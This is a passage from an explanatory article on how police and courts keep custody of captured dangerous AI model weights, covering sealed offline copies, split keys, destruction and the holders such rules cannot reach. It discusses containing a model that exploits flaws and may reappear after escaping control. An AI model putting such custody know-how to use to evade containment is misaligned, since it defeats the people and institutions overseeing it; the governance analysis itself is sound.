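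The trial also limits when the police can destroy the model. In England and Wales, they must normally keep relevant material at least until a convicted person leaves custody and any appeal is over, which could take many years. The sealed copy should stay offline during that time, with regular checks on the key holders. When the court no longer needs it, two people should destroy the key shares and the drives, confirm that the hosting companies have deleted their copies, and record what they did. The police can keep the hashes and measurements to help them recognise the model if it appears again.

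### People and models the rules can't reach

These rules work only if whoever holds the model wants to follow them. A criminal group that steals a captured model won't split the keys, and a hostile government may want the model because it is dangerous. A hobbyist may not even know that the file is dangerous. Somani and colleagues suggest that governments track computing resources, which could help find someone renting a large cluster but wouldn't find a model running on a gaming computer at home.

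Licensing would influence some careless holders, such as security firms and universities, because they have something to lose. It would also give hosting companies and police a reason to ask who is allowed to have a file. But a strict licence could make people who find a model less willing to report it. An amnesty period for handing models over would reduce that problem.

Nevo and colleagues see no value in securing particular copies of a model once its weights are public. Custody rules cannot bring the model back under control at that point, so effort is better spent fixing the flaws it exploits and helping hosting companies recognise it.
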